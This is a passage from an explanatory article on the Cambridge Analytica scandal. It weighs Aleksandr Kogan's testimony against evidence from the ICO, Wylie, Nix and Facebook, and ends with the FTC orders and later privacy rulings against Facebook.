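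SCL added GSR's material to a larger database of voter files and commercial data. A record could then combine a person's name, address and voter ID with a predicted personality and scores for party preference and voting frequency. SCL's staff computed further scores for partisanship and other characteristics. They used these to find groups of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertising.

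The ICO found nothing proprietary in the methods. Most of the work used free, common software libraries, and the staff tried different standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The ICO also doubted SCL's marketing claim that it had over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The largest source listed, as of September 2015, had 3,000 data points on 100 million people.

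### Which campaigns used the data

GSR's clearest connection with a particular client is with the political action committee of John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. It was a "super PAC", which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Wylie gave the parliamentary committee an email in which SCL's project manager discussed whether Kogan could model two-thirds of the latest "Bolton issues testing" before the remaining answers arrived. Collins said the work concerned Arkansas, North Carolina and New Hampshire. The email is good evidence that GSR's surveys and models served Bolton's project, but the passage Collins read out concerns political issues and does not mention personality.

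SCL received the data in time for the midterm elections. The ICO dated the first four batches, which covered about 2.1 million voters, to autumn 2014. That October, AggregateIQ placed advertisements, some on Facebook, for SCL's clients. The ICO understood that profiling by SCL and GSR had informed such advertising.

The evidence about Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign comes mostly from SCL's statements about its own work. Kogan told the committee that SCL had admitted using the data for Cruz. He had also heard that the campaign was partly unhappy with the product. In a talk described by Kroll (2018), Nix claimed that the campaign had divided Iowa voters into very small groups by personality and the issues they cared about, and he showed the profile of a single voter. Nix was promoting his company, and his example does not show that the messages worked. According to Sumpter, Nix later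 told Parliament that the approach had been fruitless.

There is no direct evidence that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign used GSR's data. Kogan thought it unlikely, because the data had apparently disappointed Cruz's campaign and Facebook was pressing SCL to delete them. The second reason is weak, because SCL seems to have had at least some of the data during the campaign. It searched its servers for them in early 2016, but the ICO found that staff were still deleting a database called "kogan_import" in April 2017, five months after the election.

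The ICO suspected that some of GSR's data, or models based on them, had played a part in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific GSR data had been used in any specific part of a campaign. It found evidence that SCL had used similar models, based on predicted personality traits and other measures, with data from the Republican National Committee. SCL could therefore have continued to target voters by personality without GSR's original data. The ICO ruled out any use of GSR's data in the British referendum on EU membership, because the data GSR had given SCL were about American voters.

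## Kogan's account and those who contradict it

Kogan answered questions from the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 24 April 2018 and from a subcommittee of the US Senate Commerce Committee on 19 June. He did not deny that GSR had collected the data and passed much of it on. He said in his defence that he had not knowingly broken Facebook's rules, and that thousands of other developers had also taken data from the platform.

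### Whether Kogan broke Facebook's rules

Facebook's deputy general counsel called Kogan's work a "scam" and a "fraud", and said he had lied to the company and violated its policies. The dispute is mainly about the transfer to SCL, since Facebook at the time allowed apps to collect data on users' friends. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post on 21 March 2018 that the company's policies did not let developers share data without people's consent.

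Paul Farrelly asked Kogan whether he accepted that he had broken Facebook's written terms. Kogan said he did not, because "you cannot break something that is not really your policy". He agreed only that his actions were "inconsistent with the language of this document". Farrelly suggested that Kogan was arguing semantics.

Kogan gave two reasons for this answer. One was legal advice that Facebook's user and developer terms contradicted each other, so Facebook could not defend the developer policy. He did not say which clauses conflicted. The other was that Facebook did not enforce the policy. GSR's terms, in which the company claimed the right to sell people's data, were linked to the app's page for at least a year and a half without objection from Facebook.

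In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal asked whether Facebook had known about those terms. Kogan said yes, then qualified his answer: "At the very least, they had them and could have taken a look." The second answer is better, because Facebook staff may never have opened the link to the terms, so the link does not show that Facebook approved of them.

Other evidence supports what Kogan said about enforcement. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC who testified alongside him, wrote that Facebook gave developers access to data with little or no oversight. He quoted Katherine Losse, an early Facebook employee, who recalled that developers had to delete users' data every 24 hours but that Facebook could not tell whether they did. Kogan is probably right that Facebook rarely checked. But developers had to follow the policy regardless, and Facebook acted on it after The Guardian reported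 on the project in December 2015.

Kogan also said that he had not known about the conflict. He told the committee that he believed he first became aware of it in March 2015, when GSR consulted a lawyer because it had begun to distrust Wylie's advice. In the Senate he was less sure and said spring 2015. GSR had made most of its deliveries to SCL by March, but it sent people's likes for about 500 pages under an addendum from April and finished that delivery in May. If Kogan's date is right, ignorance could explain the earlier deliveries but not the last one. His only justification for that one is the lawyer's view that Facebook could not defend its policy.

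It is harder to judge whether Kogan lied to Facebook. The best evidence that he did comes from the ICO, which reported that he asked Facebook for research access in spring 2014 although he was already in contact with SCL. But he also intended to use the data for research, so what he told Facebook may have been incomplete rather than false. The members of Parliament did not ask him about the request.

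Kogan told the Senate Commerce Committee that after noticing the conflict, "we went through various ways of letting Facebook know". He said that people from Facebook visited him in 2015 to discuss their joint research, and that he "talked a little bit" about the project without causing any concern. He had not mentioned this to the British committee, where he said that Facebook "came knocking" only after the Guardian article. He had also just told the senators that he could not recall any contact with a person at Facebook before December 2015. He presumably meant contact about the app, as he had worked with Facebook's researchers since 2013, but even then the two answers are hard to reconcile.

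### Chancellor's job at Facebook

Joseph Chancellor, Kogan's partner in GSR, started work at Facebook in November 2015, a month before the Guardian article. Kogan said that Chancellor had a second child and needed a steadier income than a start-up could offer. Kogan's laboratory, which had a good relationship with Facebook, recommended Chancellor for a job there. Facebook had already hired Kogan's previous postdoctoral researcher.

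Damian Collins, the chair of the British committee, said that if the project was a fraud, the accusation must apply to Chancellor too. Kogan agreed "on the spirit", but said he was glad that Facebook had not acted against Chancellor. He did not think Facebook believed its own accusations. He thought it was managing a public relations crisis and found it convenient to blame one rogue developer. He called himself "the unlucky person that ended up somehow linked to the Trump campaign".

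Chancellor had owned half of GSR and built its first models, yet Facebook still employed him when its lawyer condemned Kogan. This is good evidence that Facebook treated the two men differently, but not that Kogan had followed the rules. Facebook may have hired Chancellor without understanding what GSR had done, and then kept him to avoid the embarrassment of dismissing him.

Kogan told the Senate that, as he understood it, Chancellor had disclosed the project at his job interview with Facebook, and Facebook had raised no objection. If this is true, someone at Facebook knew about the project before the press reported it. But Kogan was not at the interview, and he did not say whether Chancellor had mentioned the transfer to SCL or only a project that used Facebook data.

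### The disputes with Wylie

Kogan and Wylie disagree about why they stopped working together. Wylie said he refused to work with Kogan after realising that Kogan was setting up a private company with Nix instead of the academic institute Wylie had expected. Kogan called this "a fabrication" when Brendan O'Hara, a member of the British committee, put it to him. He said Wylie had told him to set up a company, and then wanted to work with him after leaving SCL. He said they fell out because Wylie's company, Eunoia, took GSR's data and never delivered the commercial datasets it had promised in return.

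Most of the evidence favours Kogan. Wylie was still working with him on SCL's behalf when it signed its contract with GSR in June 2014, so he must have known that Kogan had a company. Wylie himself told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in March 2018 that Kogan had offered to do the work if SCL covered the costs, and to "figure out some kind of commercial deal after". SCL paid GSR £3.14, because a contract needs some payment to be valid. None of this suggests that Wylie objected to a commercial arrangement.

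The ICO also had evidence of the transfer to Eunoia. Wylie told the committee that he had not used the data for any client since then, and that he believed it "got deleted" in 2015 "on my end", which implies that he had kept a copy. The date fits Kogan's statement that GSR told Eunoia early that year to destroy the data. Kogan and Wylie disagree about who first suggested a for-profit company, and the evidence does not show which of them is right.

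Kogan also blamed Wylie for the app's terms of service. In his Senate statement, Kogan wrote that Wylie had presented himself as an expert in data law and guided GSR on legal requirements. He told the senators that Wylie sent him the terms in early June 2014 and asked him only to fill in GSR's address. Even if this is true, Wylie represented SCL, the customer that wanted the data, so Kogan had good reason to get independent advice. When Farrelly pressed him, Kogan acknowledged that GSR was his company and that he should have found better guidance.

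They also disagree about whether Facebook slowed the app down in the summer of 2014. Wylie recalled that around July, Facebook limited how much data the app could retrieve, which delayed Kogan for a couple of days. Wylie said Kogan told him he had discussed the problem with Facebook's engineers. If so, Facebook would have known about the project a year and a half before the Guardian article. But Wylie said he had not taken part in those conversations and did not know whether Kogan's account of them was true.

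Kogan denied it. He said he knew no engineers at Facebook and had searched his records for any mention of the problem. He found only a message from Wylie in late June asking whether "the Facebook blackout" had affected them, and his own reply that he was not aware of one. He added that Facebook had told reporters the slowdown never happened. Facebook had an obvious reason to deny it, but Wylie's story would have helped Kogan's defence, because it meant that Facebook's staff had seen the app collecting data on a large scale and let it continue. Kogan's denial is therefore more credible than most of what he said about Wylie.

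### Nix's denial

On 27 February 2018, before the scandal broke, Collins asked Nix whether any of his company's data came from GSR. Nix said GSR had done some research in 2014 which "proved to be fruitless so the answer is no". When Collins then asked whether GSR had supplied any data or information, Nix again said no.

When Collins read a shortened version of these answers to Kogan two months later, Kogan called the second a "total fabrication" and agreed that Nix had lied. But when Collins asked about Nix's claim that the company's datasets were not based on information from GSR, Kogan said this could be true, "depending on what the datasets are now".

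Documents that Wylie gave the committee contradict Nix. They include the contract with Nix's signature, invoices, and figures on how many Facebook profiles the companies had matched to voters. If the research was fruitless, that could explain why the company no longer used the data, but not why Nix denied ever receiving any. When Nix returned to the committee in June 2018, he conceded that he should have answered yes.

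### What Kogan asked about the work

Kogan knew that SCL would use the data in American elections. He told the committee that he could hardly have missed this, since "Elections" was in the company's name. After the American project, he talked with Nix about political campaigning in the UK, but he said nothing came of it.

Kogan knew that the work was for Republicans, but did not ask which ones. He said he would not have recognised most candidates' names and rarely had a strong opinion on whether a politician was good or bad. As a scientist, he said, he preferred to answer "I don't know" unless he had a lot of evidence. Farrelly replied that people who do not ask do not get the evidence, and when he suggested that Kogan had not bothered, Kogan said, "I didn't bother, no".

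This answer makes it more believable that he had not heard of John Bolton's super PAC, one of SCL's clients, at the time. It also weakens his defence that he relied on others for guidance, because he could have asked SCL what the surveys were for.

Farrelly also asked whether the University of Cambridge had approved the arrangement. Kogan said that its ethics committees had reviewed all his academic work, but that it had no procedure for reviewing a company's commercial deals. He said the university could later accept a company's data under a data transfer agreement if they were useful for research. But research was part of the deal from the start. "I was rewarded with data", Kogan told Farrelly. The arrangement let him collect data for his research without an ethics review of how he obtained them. Wylie thought the deal would have appealed to an academic because SCL offered more money than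 any grant, without the usual compliance checks.

Kogan's affiliation with a university in St Petersburg also caused suspicion. Wylie told the committee that Russian intelligence could easily have obtained the data by installing a keylogger on Kogan's computer, though he did not accuse Kogan of knowingly helping Russia. Kogan replied that he had only given a few talks at the university and lent his name to a grant for cyberbullying research, and that the data were on a server in Oregon and never on his laptop.

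### Deletion and the settlement with Facebook

After the Guardian article of December 2015, Facebook banned the app and told Kogan to delete the data and everything derived from them. It also made him delete country-level friendship figures that Facebook itself had given his laboratory, although they had nothing to do with SCL. He and his students had about ten papers in progress that used those figures, and Facebook said it would suspend work on the unrelated datasets until he had resolved the matter. Kogan said this gave him a strong reason to comply, and that he also feared a lawsuit from one of the largest companies in the world.

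Kogan said that he deleted the data, including the models, and certified this to Facebook in the first half of 2016. He also signed a confidentiality agreement, but refused to tell the British committee when he had signed it or what it contained. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, in a written question, gave Facebook's date for the signing as June 2016, about six months after the demand. By the time of the Senate hearing, Kogan believed Facebook had waived the agreement so that he could speak freely.

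Simon Hart, another member of the British committee, asked what Facebook had done to check that the data were gone. "None at all", Kogan said. Earlier in the session, he had praised Facebook for "a pretty thorough job of investigating the issue". The answers are compatible if he meant that Facebook had questioned everyone involved but had not inspected their computers. He argued that an inspection would find only files that an honest person had overlooked, because a dishonest one could hide a hard drive under a mattress.

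That is true of a hidden copy, but inspectors can find data that a company has left on its own servers. The ICO's investigators later found that SCL's staff were still deleting a database of Kogan's data in April 2017. An earlier inspection by Facebook might have found that database.

Facebook relied on unchecked assurances in its advertising business too. Its chief technical officer, Mike Schroepfer, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee two days after Kogan's appearance that advertisers who uploaded mailing lists had to certify that they had obtained them legally. Facebook received the lists in scrambled form, so it could not verify this.

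Kogan was confident that his own laboratory and the researcher in Toronto had deleted their copies. He was less sure about SCL and Eunoia. SCL told him orally in 2016 that it would delete the data, but he had no way to make it do so. Wylie said that Facebook wrote to him only in August 2016 to ask whether he still had the data, and did nothing more until he went public.

Facebook suspended Kogan's and Wylie's accounts on 16 March 2018, the day before newspapers published Wylie's story. Kogan said Facebook also asked that month to inspect his app's data, but then "simply went away". He began searching for leftover files himself. In April he told the committee that he could not delete any he found, given the circumstances. He would not say definitively that he had nothing left until he had finished checking.

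### The apology and the unanswered questions

Kogan apologised at the Senate hearing. He said he had been wrong not to appreciate how people would feel about GSR using their data, "and for that, I'm deeply sorry". He had thought that collecting and transferring data this way was normal, and that the people concerned knew it happened regularly.

This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that he helped add a privacy promise to the survey because about half of the participants had refused access to their Facebook data. If the allegation is true, he had direct evidence in 2014 that many people objected.

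In his Senate statement, Kogan recommended that companies tell people exactly how their data will be used, and gave advertising about political campaigns as an example. GSR's own terms did not give users that level of detail.

After the hearing, five senators sent Kogan 27 written questions. They asked what data the app had collected, who had received them, who might still have a copy, and when he had told Facebook about the conflict with its policy. "No Response Provided" appears after every one in the official record, while the other two witnesses answered theirs. Kogan's silence leaves his claim to have warned Facebook in 2015 without dates or documents to support it, though it does not prove that his testimony was false.

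### The FTC orders and later cases

In March 2019, Kogan sued Facebook for defamation in New York over its public statements about him. Meanwhile, the FTC was investigating him, Nix and Cambridge Analytica. It announced settlements with the two men in July and finalized them in December. Neither man admitted or denied the allegations, and neither paid a fine.

The orders prohibit Kogan and Nix from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or sell personal information. They also require both men to destroy any data collected through the GSR App and any work derived from it. Kogan had told Facebook three years earlier that he had already done this, but he could now face legal penalties if he kept anything.

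Facebook received the largest penalty, agreeing in July 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion over its privacy practices. Regulators in other countries pursued Facebook rather than Kogan. In September 2024, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook had broken the country's privacy law by failing to obtain meaningful consent or protect users' data, and Facebook sought to appeal to the Supreme Court. In December 2024, its parent company, Meta, agreed to an A$50 million payment programme to settle a case brought by Australia's privacy regulator. The programme covers Australians who installed the app or had a Facebook friend who did.
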